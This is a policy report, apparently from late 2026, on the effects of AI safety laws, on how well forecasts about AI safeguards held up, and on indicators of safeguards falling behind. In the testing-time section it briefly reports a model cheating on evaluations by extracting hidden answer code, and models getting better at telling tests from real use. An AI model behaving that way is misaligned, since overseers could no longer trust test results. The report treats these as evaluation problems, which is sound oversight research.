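SB 53's requirement to justify changes evidently didn't make them much easier to find. The rise from 60% to 67% could easily be chance. If every change were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 17. The changes come from only eight revisions, so the uncertainty is probably larger than that. Language models also did much of the classification, and no one else independently checked Zhu's decisions.

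Zhu found no explanation for xAI's revisions. One revision, between December 2025 and June 2026, contained 44 material changes, including 24 that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. SB 53 was in force by June, but it doesn't define a material modification, so xAI may dispute that it had to publish a justification. A company can also comply by publishing only a general explanation. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change instead.

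The share of changes that weakened commitments was slightly lower after SB 53 took effect, so these figures don't support the worry that companies will promise less once breaking a promise is illegal. However, companies may have started weakening their frameworks while the bill was still before the legislature.

### Why these comparisons fall short of proof

A simple way to estimate a law's effect is to subtract the change among companies it doesn't cover from the change among those it does:

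effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

FLI's 2026 index graded five American companies and four others. As a simplification, treat the Americans as covered by SB 53 and the others as uncovered. By METR's count, all five American companies already had a safety framework in December 2025, and they still had one in June 2026. None of the other four had one on either date. The estimated effect on publication is therefore

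(100% − 100%) − (0% − 0%) = 0

According to its own text, SB 53 copied existing practice. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, quotes a passage from the law stating that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. Looking only at the 2026 figures would therefore overstate the law's effect, crediting it with a difference of 100 percentage points.

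The law could not raise a share that was already 100%, so it would be unfair to conclude that it had no effect. It may have improved the contents. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened 13, while weakening or removing 11. But the comparison doesn't show whether Meta made these changes because of SB 53, the EU's deadlines or its new closed models.

A law can look weaker than it is when companies comply early. If a company installs a filter in June because a legal requirement takes effect in August, the filter would be counted as voluntary in a before-and-after comparison. Carmakers were also fitting stability control years before it became compulsory.

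It is just as easy to give a legal deadline too much credit. Google DeepMind's own framework and test results are enough to explain why it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards, even though the release came the day before the EU's duties began.

Nearly all this evidence concerns documents. A company could publish an excellent framework without changing the filters in its products. The AI Office may know more about products, but most of what providers told it during the compliance dialogues is not public.

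### Federal bills and built-in delay

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals to regulate advanced AI, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

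| Law or draft | Months from becoming law to main duties |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 12 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 12, with fines possible after 24 |
| SAFE AI Act draft | 18 for most measures |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 40 |

SB 53 could start quickly because it mainly required documents that most affected companies already had. The draft SAFE AI Act would require new institutions, which need time to hire evaluators and write rules. But at METR's recent doubling time of about 4.3 months, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow about 18-fold in the eighteen months before most of the draft's measures began.

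### Whether law can reach the laggards

The case for legal deadlines starts with the failure of voluntary promises. More than half of the companies that still owed a framework after the Seoul summit missed the deadline and faced no consequences. The threat of losing access to the European market may influence companies that aren't bothered by a bad grade from FLI.

That threat is credible only if the AI Office uses its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their safety practices after recent incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

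*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since warned EU leaders that the strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs staff who can check those declarations.

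Companies can also respond to a law by delaying or withholding a product where the law applies. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes released new models late in those markets or not at all. A delayed release protects Europeans from an unready model, but it doesn't get the safeguard to customers elsewhere any sooner.

The main argument against detailed rules is that they may lock in the wrong controls. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting leaves society exposed. For example, if a law in early 2025 had required the design of Anthropic's first classifiers, companies might have had to keep using it after a much cheaper version became available.

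Singer and colleagues favour laws like SB 53, which let companies design their own safeguards and give governments the power to verify them. AEI, a free-market think tank, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. This approach avoids locking a particular filter into law, but it also lets an unambitious company set itself weak requirements.

The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent applied only from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. X had announced its own limits on Grok's image tool almost eleven months earlier, but the ban also covers companies that have never had a scandal.

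## Forecasts by tournaments, markets and expert panels, and how they fared

A few public forecasts about AI cover safeguards, company conduct or laws. Some have passed their deadlines, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Three of the benchmarks measure ability: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and Something Something v2 (short videos). The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, measures robustness, meaning how well a system recognises what is in a small picture after an attacker has changed the pixels slightly to fool it.

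| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% | +11 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that robustness was the only one of four benchmarks to fall short of the forecast. This single result is weak evidence that safety advances more slowly than ability, though some people cite it as a sign of that. If one of the four had fallen short at random, there would have been a one-in-four chance of it being robustness. The shortfall was also under four points and within the range that forecasters had considered possible, whereas the MATH and MMLU results were far outside what they expected.

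Adversarial CIFAR-10 also measures what researchers can achieve on tiny images, not whether a company has switched on a filter. Steinhardt's review the following year, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), scored only the MATH and MMLU forecasts, so it did not check whether robustness fell short of forecasts again.

The contest is better evidence that forecasters underestimated AI ability. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. By June 2022, the score had already reached the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. A forecaster who expects a dangerous ability years too late will underestimate adoption lag, even if they correctly predict when the safeguard will arrive.

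The size of the MATH error was partly luck, because the 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. In the second year, Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low. Steinhardt's forecasts were better, with the MATH result at their 41st percentile and the MMLU result at their 66th. The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better still. Such comparisons are rarely possible for safeguards, because few questions about them repeat from year to year.

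### Resolved questions about company conduct

Metaculus combines volunteers' probability estimates into a community forecast. Its resolved questions about AI companies mostly concern how the companies organise and restrain their work, rather than filters or identity checks in products.

| Question, shortened | Community forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some leading laboratory has no internal safety team in 2026 | 64% (September 2025) | Yes | 0.13 |
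| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause in all training runs above a certain size, before 2026 | 2.5% (by June 2025) | No | 0.0006 |
| Three or more leading laboratories jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities, before 2026 | 10% (by June 2025) | No | 0.01 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI practise emergency response plans, before 2025 | 0.1% each (December 2024) | No for all three | 0.000001 |

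On safety teams, Metaculus asked, "Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team" in 2026, 2030 or 2036? By June 2026 Metaculus had resolved the 2026 part as yes. That sounds alarming, but a single laboratory is enough for a yes. If there were eight leading laboratories and each independently had a 12% chance of lacking a team, the chance that at least one lacked it would be

1 − 0.88⁸ ≈ 64%

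So the community could have given 64% even if it expected nearly every laboratory to have a team. Forecasters also seem to think the problem will become rarer. Between September 2025 and June 2026 they lowered the probability for 2030 from 37% to 28% and left the probability for 2036 at 20%.

The forecasts on a pause in training show how much a score depends on the forecast's date. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, ran a copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. Its price implied a 12% chance in December 2024 and 4% in February 2025. The Metaculus forecast was 2.5% by June, 0.3% in September and 0.1% in October. Much of this fall reflects the shrinking time left before the deadline. None of the three companies announced such a pause, so the December price would score 0.014 and the October forecast almost zero. The emergency-plan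 forecasts in the table date from the last month before the deadline, so they are not evidence of skill either.

The Metaculus community also lowered its forecast for the joint commitment, from 10% to 0.5% by November 2025, and Metaculus later resolved the question as no.

Another question was "Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior before 2026?" In October 2025 Metaculus users gave Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 4% and xAI 3%. The Google DeepMind figure makes no sense if the question is read literally, because the company had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think two months earlier. The resolution criteria were presumably narrower, such as requiring evaluation by particular outsiders. The 20% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.04 if the answer was no and 0.64 if it was yes.

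A group of questions from September 2023 gives a rough base rate for how often companies act voluntarily. The questions covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with a deadline at the end of 2024.

| Measure | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a model because of dangerous capabilities | No | No | No |
| Creating a board risk committee | No | No | Yes |
| Practising an emergency response plan | No | No | No |
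| Having a merge-and-assist clause | No | No | Yes |

The Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses*, asked about promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to very powerful AI and to help it instead. OpenAI had already made that promise in its 2018 charter, so its board committee was the only new measure among the twelve answers. Someone who always predicted no change would have been right on eleven of the twelve. However, the companies may have had no reason to pause a model in those fifteen months, and an emergency drill might not appear in any public record.

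Forecasters were sometimes too hopeful. In Metaculus' *Will these AI labs launch a mechanism to enable users to understand*, they estimated the chance that each of five laboratories would offer users a way to recognise content from its AIs before July 2024. None did. The community's baseline score was −0.5, on a scale where saying 50% throughout earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100, so forecasters must have put the chance far too high for much of that time.

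### Forecasts of when models would become dangerous

Several developers' frameworks call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of danger, so a forecast of when models will reach that level is indirectly a forecast of when the safeguards will be required. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the survey's organisers.

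The median forecasts for ability benchmarks were mostly accurate. For example, forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters were less accurate about the danger ratings that OpenAI gives its own models.

| OpenAI's rating in 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
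| Model autonomy rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion rises from medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The three scores average 0.26, about what a forecaster would score by saying 50% every time. Many forecasters doubted that a model could meaningfully help a non-expert create a weapon. Some may also have been too cynical about OpenAI, expecting it to avoid reporting a higher risk. Three quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, so they were not inclined to dismiss the danger. Anyone who planned around the forecasters' 30% would still have expected OpenAI's stronger safeguards later than they came.

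The Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* led to a dispute about what its forecast meant. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's label for models that need its stronger protections. The market's criteria described a system that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomous abilities. Its creator, Zvi Mowshowitz, would decide the result by personal judgement, giving a lot of weight to Anthropic's statements.

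The market resolved yes on 23 May 2025, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. One trader objected that Anthropic had called the protections precautionary and had not determined that the model had passed the threshold. The reply was that a model counts as ASL-3 if Anthropic has to release it with ASL-3 precautions.

The objection was reasonable because the criteria described a dangerous model, while the evidence was a safeguard that Anthropic had switched on in case its model was dangerous. But the disputed result was the useful one for forecasting safeguards, because it recorded the date of adoption. Asking separately about Anthropic's finding and its protections would have avoided the dispute.

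An earlier version of the market, with a deadline of the end of 2024, stood at 13% at one point. Anthropic released no model with ASL-3 protections that year, so that price would get a Brier score of 0.017.

### The security forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over most AI research by the end of 2027. One of its supplements, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts how well the leading American and Chinese companies will protect their models' weights from theft. It rates their security on five levels adapted from RAND, a research institute. To reach a level, a company must have a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of the corresponding level who spends up to two months trying to steal the weights.

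| Period | Predicted level for the leading American company | Attackers it could stop | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 2026 | 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| Early 2027 | 4 | State-backed groups | Up to $10 million |
| Around the end of 2027 | 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

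Dean reasons that companies had little incentive to tighten security in 2025, partly because doing so would restrict their own researchers' access to the models. In the scenario, security rises to level 4 after China steals the best American model, and level 5 requires extensive government help.

Outsiders know too little to score Dean's forecast. Anthropic adopted its own level 3 protections in May 2025, before Dean's date for level 3, but the two define the level differently. Anthropic promised in its framework to make theft by non-state attackers "unlikely", without giving a number. Dean's definition requires a 95% chance of preventing theft, even by insiders.

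A theft would not settle whether the forecast was right. A company with a 95% chance of stopping each attempt still has about a 40% chance of losing its weights at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A long period without a known theft would not settle it either, because thieves might have gone unnoticed or never tried. To score the forecast, someone would have to run realistic attacks on the companies and publish the results, which the companies have good reasons to keep secret.

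### Forecasts that are still open

In January 2025 a Metaculus user opened the question *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), which concerns tests for dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. It belongs to a Metaculus index of readiness for very powerful AI, based on what participants in a November 2024 workshop most wanted to know about the world of 2030. The community put the chance of such a release at 51% by June 2025, 60% in October 2025 and 75% in June 2026.

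The rise looks like growing pessimism about outside testing, but there is another possible reason. Suppose developers release ten frontier models in 2029 and each independently has a 93% chance of getting an outside evaluation. The chance that at least one goes without is then

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

With nineteen models instead of ten, the probability is 75%. Forecasters could have moved from about 51% to 75% just by expecting more models, without expecting any developer to become less careful. A question about the share of models with outside evaluations would distinguish between the two explanations.

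Other forecasts moved over roughly the same period.

| Question, shortened | October or November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model comes out in 2029 without third-party evaluation | 60% | 75% |
| A US law, regulation or executive order requires safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 | 25% | 34% |
| The chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commits to specific limits on AI autonomy before 2027 | 22% | 10% |
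| Every frontier laboratory collaborates with another on safety research on 1 January 2030 | 7% | 11% |

The forecasts in the table suggest that people came to expect somewhat more from the US government and less from chief executives, though only 97 people answered the Metaculus question about chief executives. Security rules look more likely than safety checks. In 2026, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that the US would pass legislation before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models.

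Expert panels survey a selected group rather than anyone who visits a website. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), along with superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked both groups when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

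Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and to the EU powers that would begin in August. Those who expected a later one argued that governments would have less need to act if companies chose to hold back dangerous models, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether it can be released.

The US directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came on 12 June, two days after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute decided the directive did not count because the question was about initial release and the models were already out.

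The result follows from the question's wording, and a small change would have reversed it. A forecaster who had given a 5% chance of a restriction by the end of June 2026 would score 0.0025 on this directive alone if the question said "restrict the initial public release", but 0.90 if it said "restrict access to a public model". The second wording would also have better matched the question of when safeguards reach products.

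### Why good questions are scarce

Vague promises are one obstacle to writing forecasting questions. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts* describes an attempt to write one about whether AI companies would break their safety commitments. Google DeepMind's framework listed protections that "may" apply. In its own framework, OpenAI promised to "focus our efforts" on solving the safety problems if a model reached the critical level. Neither phrase names an action that outsiders could look for.

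The post's eventual solution was to count only actions that follow words such as "will", "shall" or "commit to", and to interpret them as leniently as possible. For example, Anthropic would break its security promise only if there were credible reports that its leaders thought a theft was "not unlikely" and then did nothing, so a careless company with discreet leaders would pass.

The same criteria count a company as breaking a commitment if it formally weakens one. Anthropic's decision to give up its unilateral pause pledge might therefore qualify, even though Anthropic announced the decision and gave reasons. But the question applies only if a company develops a model at OpenAI's critical level for weapons risk, so it may never produce a result.

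Hidden facts are harder to deal with, because better wording can't reveal what happens inside a company. Question writers can instead ask about something visible, such as whether a system card describes a filter, but then a company can change the answer by changing what it publishes. The post also used something visible when it proposed asking whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints board members, would appoint directors with expertise in AI safety or security. Outsiders can check these appointments, but they are only weakly linked to the safeguards customers get.

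Careful criteria help when the event is public. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 June 2024, will Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger, or Twitter announce that* (2023) concerned labels on posts that AI may have written. The criteria excluded notes written by users, labels on images and research that did not lead to an announced policy, but included labels shown only to some users or in some regions. The result was no, which nobody could easily dispute, and the crowd's final forecast of 10% scored 0.01. However, a yes would not have required wide adoption, since a label in one small country would have counted even with coverage close to zero.

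In 2019 Metaculus opened *Before 2025, will laws be in place requiring that AI systems*, a question about whether AI systems that imitate people would have to reveal what they are. The 213 forecasters gave this a 23% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question, so the forecast had no result to be scored against. On Manifold, *Will the US government require AI labs to run safety/alignment evals* stood at 6% in December 2025. One trader argued that the 2023 executive order on AI should be enough for a yes once a government agency had written the testing standards.

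Few people forecast AI safeguards. On Metaculus in 2026, about 1,700 people had forecast when the first "weakly general" AI would arrive, and about 1,900 had done so for the first general AI. Only 63 had forecast whether a frontier model would be released in 2029 without outside evaluation, while 41 had made forecasts about safety teams and 21 about board risk committees.

Mistakes can stay uncorrected in a market with so few traders. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* had five in December 2025. Their prices implied a 50% chance that Anthropic would reach the next danger level before the first half of 2028, but only a 48% chance that it would do so before the second half. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because anything that happens before the earlier date also happens before the later one. In a busy market, someone would have corrected the prices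 for an easy profit.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which posed questions and collected forecasts from several thousand people, including analysts and specialists, has ended.

### What experts want and what they expect

In 2023 GovAI surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about what labs building very capable AI should do. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that these labs should test their models for dangerous abilities, get third-party audits of the models and place safety restrictions on their use.

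Such strong agreement appears to have been a poor forecast, even though some of the experts worked at the companies concerned. By the end of 2025, the AI Agent Index documented third-party testing for only three of 30 products. If undocumented testing counts as none, someone who had given each product a 98% chance of being tested would have had a Brier score of 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50%.

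The comparison is a little unfair, since GovAI asked about the laboratories and the index covers a wider range of companies. The Metaculus forecasts, which concern the most advanced models, also fall well short of what the experts wanted. In June 2026 the community expected at least one such model to be released in 2029 without an outside evaluation. But the forecasters and the experts are different people, and a single developer skipping the evaluation would resolve the question as yes, so the forecast doesn't show that the experts had changed their minds.

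A policy Delphi study can more directly measure the gap between what experts want and what they expect. It asks the same experts how desirable and how likely each measure is, then lets them revise their answers after seeing one another's. One such study on AI found a gap among its participants. An expert survey like GovAI's is still useful to forecasters, because wide agreement on a safeguard suggests that a company adopting it won't face much principled opposition, and some of the people who agree may be in a position to push for it. But a survey about what companies should do leaves out the cost, delay and loss of customers that adopting a safeguard can bring.

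### Whether forecasters lean one way

The resolved forecasts erred in both directions. Forecasters were too optimistic about tools for recognising AI content, but OpenAI gave its models a high rating for weapons risk, and so needed its stronger safeguards, sooner than they expected. They correctly predicted that the leading laboratories would not pause training or jointly restrain their models.

These results fit the histories of individual safeguards. Companies acted promptly when a model reached a threshold in their own frameworks, but otherwise often did little until they were forced to. A forecaster could reasonably start with a low probability for a voluntary measure with no trigger, and a higher one for a safeguard that a framework requires at a level the next model may reach. This is a guess based on a handful of cases, and I would not treat it as a measured bias.

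 The evidence is too thin for more than that.

There is also less evidence than the number of answers suggests, because most of these questions concern the same three companies, and whatever leads one of them to act may lead the others to act too. In *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, Metaculus warns that treating related questions as independent overstates the statistical significance of results from its own contests.

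*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of a larger set of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A year after that analysis, the first results of Steinhardt's contest showed that forecasters had greatly underestimated progress.

Suppose forecasters give safeguards a 20% chance of arriving on time, and the true rate is 30%. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 140 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At ten questions a year, collecting them would take fourteen years.

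## Indicators that would show safeguards falling behind

Scored forecasts accumulate too slowly to show in time that safeguards are falling behind, so early warning has to come from measurements that change within weeks or months. Companies and testers already publish the data for several such measurements, although all of them can be misleading.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which change only after something has gone wrong, from leading indicators, which change while there is still time to act. At a chemical plant, the number of leaks is a lagging indicator, and the number of overdue valve inspections is a leading one. Leading indicators are more useful but harder to trust, because most overdue inspections never lead to a leak.

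An indicator also has to measure the relevant risk. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company's injury rate had been improving. That rate mostly reflected falls and similar accidents, and an independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken it for evidence about the risk of explosions. A rising number of AI safety frameworks could similarly mislead people if the filters in products were getting worse.

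*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that AI companies pair each key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of danger, with a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold. If the company can't meet that control threshold, it should pause development or release until it can.

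Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's risk indicator is a model's score on a virology test, with a threshold of 50%, and its control indicator is the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak, with a threshold of 40 hours. The score is now 30% and rises by 5 points a month, so it will reach its threshold in four months. The jailbreak time is now 10 hours and rises by 5 hours a month, so it will reach its threshold in six months. The safeguard is on course to be two months late, and the company can see this four months before the score reaches the risk threshold.

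Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real company. All twelve published frameworks scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company will accept, and many describe their thresholds with words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Outsiders therefore have to use rougher indicators.

### Eight candidates

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Recent value | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
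| Card delay | Date of system card − date of release | Release notes, system cards | About three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Leads, weakly |
| Testing time | Working days outside testers have with a model before release | System cards, testers' reports | 10 for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Leads |
| Open-weight gap | Date an open model's weights come out − date a public closed model first matched it | Benchmark trackers | 64 days overall, 6–7 months for hacking (autumn 2026) | Leads |
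| Time to protection | Date the safeguard goes live − date the developer finds the ability | System cards | Zero or less for customers in three 2025 cases | Lags |
| Spread | Date of the fourth company's adoption − date of the first's | System cards | 7 months for biology filters | Lags |
| Coverage | Protected combinations of model and access route ÷ all combinations | Product documentation | No public figure | Leads |
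| Strength ratio | Cost of breaking the strongest safeguard ÷ cost of breaking the weakest | FAR.AI's tests | At least 69 (July 2026) | Leads |
| Revision balance | Clauses weakened or removed ÷ clauses strengthened | Successive frameworks | About 2.6 (2026) | Leads |

### Late and missing system cards

In early 2025, OpenAI and Google released products before publishing their system cards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's card for Deep Research came weeks after the product. Google told Fortune on 2 April that more safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro were "forthcoming", but had published no card a week later. Google also said that it had tested the model before release. A delayed card is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards themselves, because the model may have been tested on time.

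A company can keep its delay at zero by publishing a thin card on time. Critics complained, for example, that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. A company can also call a release experimental, as Google did, or treat a new product as a version of a model that already has a card.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author first criticised this as a release without safety tests and said OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro. They then added a correction saying that the Pro products are probably the same underlying models with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI may reasonably think that one card is enough for both, but it had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology because extra computing can improve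 the results. The delay for GPT-5.4 Pro is therefore either zero or still growing, depending on whether Pro counts as a separate product.

The share of releases that have a card within seven days is a better indicator than the average delay, which would leave out cards that never appear. The share counts every product the company sells under its own name.

### Testing time

The best-known evidence that testing time has shrunk is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI allowed six months of testing for GPT-4 but only days for o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter.

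Published figures for outside testers are less dramatic. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen), a list that an AI model compiled and a person only spot-checked. The last is from METR (2026).

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
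| o3, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

METR's testing times rose after 2024 and have since fallen back to about two weeks, so they show no steady decline. They also seem to conflict with the Financial Times's reporting on o3, although both accounts could be right if OpenAI's internal teams had less time than METR.

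All nine times are shorter than the minimum of 20 working days that the EU's code of practice recommends for most tests of large-scale risks. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. However, longer access requires more supervision from the company and may delay the release.

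A company could meet the 20-day target by providing an early version of the model for testing. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before release, but had tested an early snapshot. AISI tested GPT-5.5 close to release but could not verify the final safeguards, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) notes.

Extra days of testing also help less if the model's behavior makes the results unreliable. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also report that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

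If internal use of a model is already dangerous, the useful indicator is the number of days of testing before a company's own staff and agents start using it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Some testers want access during training instead. Companies seldom publish the date when internal use begins.

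Safety teams also need time to interpret test results before release, because even twenty days of testing is of little use if the results arrive the evening before launch. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives full credit only to developers that state roughly how long their safety teams had to interpret the results.

### The open-weight gap

Filters on hosted products protect against determined attackers only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones on a general index from Artificial Analysis. He counts the days from when a public closed model first matched or beat an open model's score to when the open model's weights came out. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. Earlier flagship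 models were 71 (Llama 3.1 405B) to 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind.

By 3 December, 29 days later, the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, although the model and its score had not changed. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a better open model appears, so only values from release days are comparable. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

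The gap depends even more on which ability the tester measures.

| What the tester compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (Raschka) | 64 days |
| General ability, Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 175 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
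| Hacking, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4–7 months |

The hacking figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test, with GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. Kimi K3 shows why a general index is a poor guide to a particular danger. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on such an index, but The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in British and American hacking tests.

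Developers can also train a model to score highly on well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, but 8 to 10 months behind on ones whose questions are secret.

The gap in months between open and closed models can shrink even if open models are not catching up. Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind on its general index, equivalent to four months of progress. If closed models began to improve twice as fast and open ones stayed 8 points behind, the gap would fall to two months. Defenders would have less time, but the shorter gap would not mean that open developers were closing in.

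The price of using open models for hacking is another indicator. AISI paid an estimated $0.28 per task to run the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar hacking ability, on tasks that both solved every time. Attackers who wait five months for the open model therefore get similar ability at about a forty-fifth of the price. An open model can also be dangerous without matching the best closed one. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

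Government reviews may not track this gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework examines some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly leaves out open ones.

### Time to protection, spread and coverage

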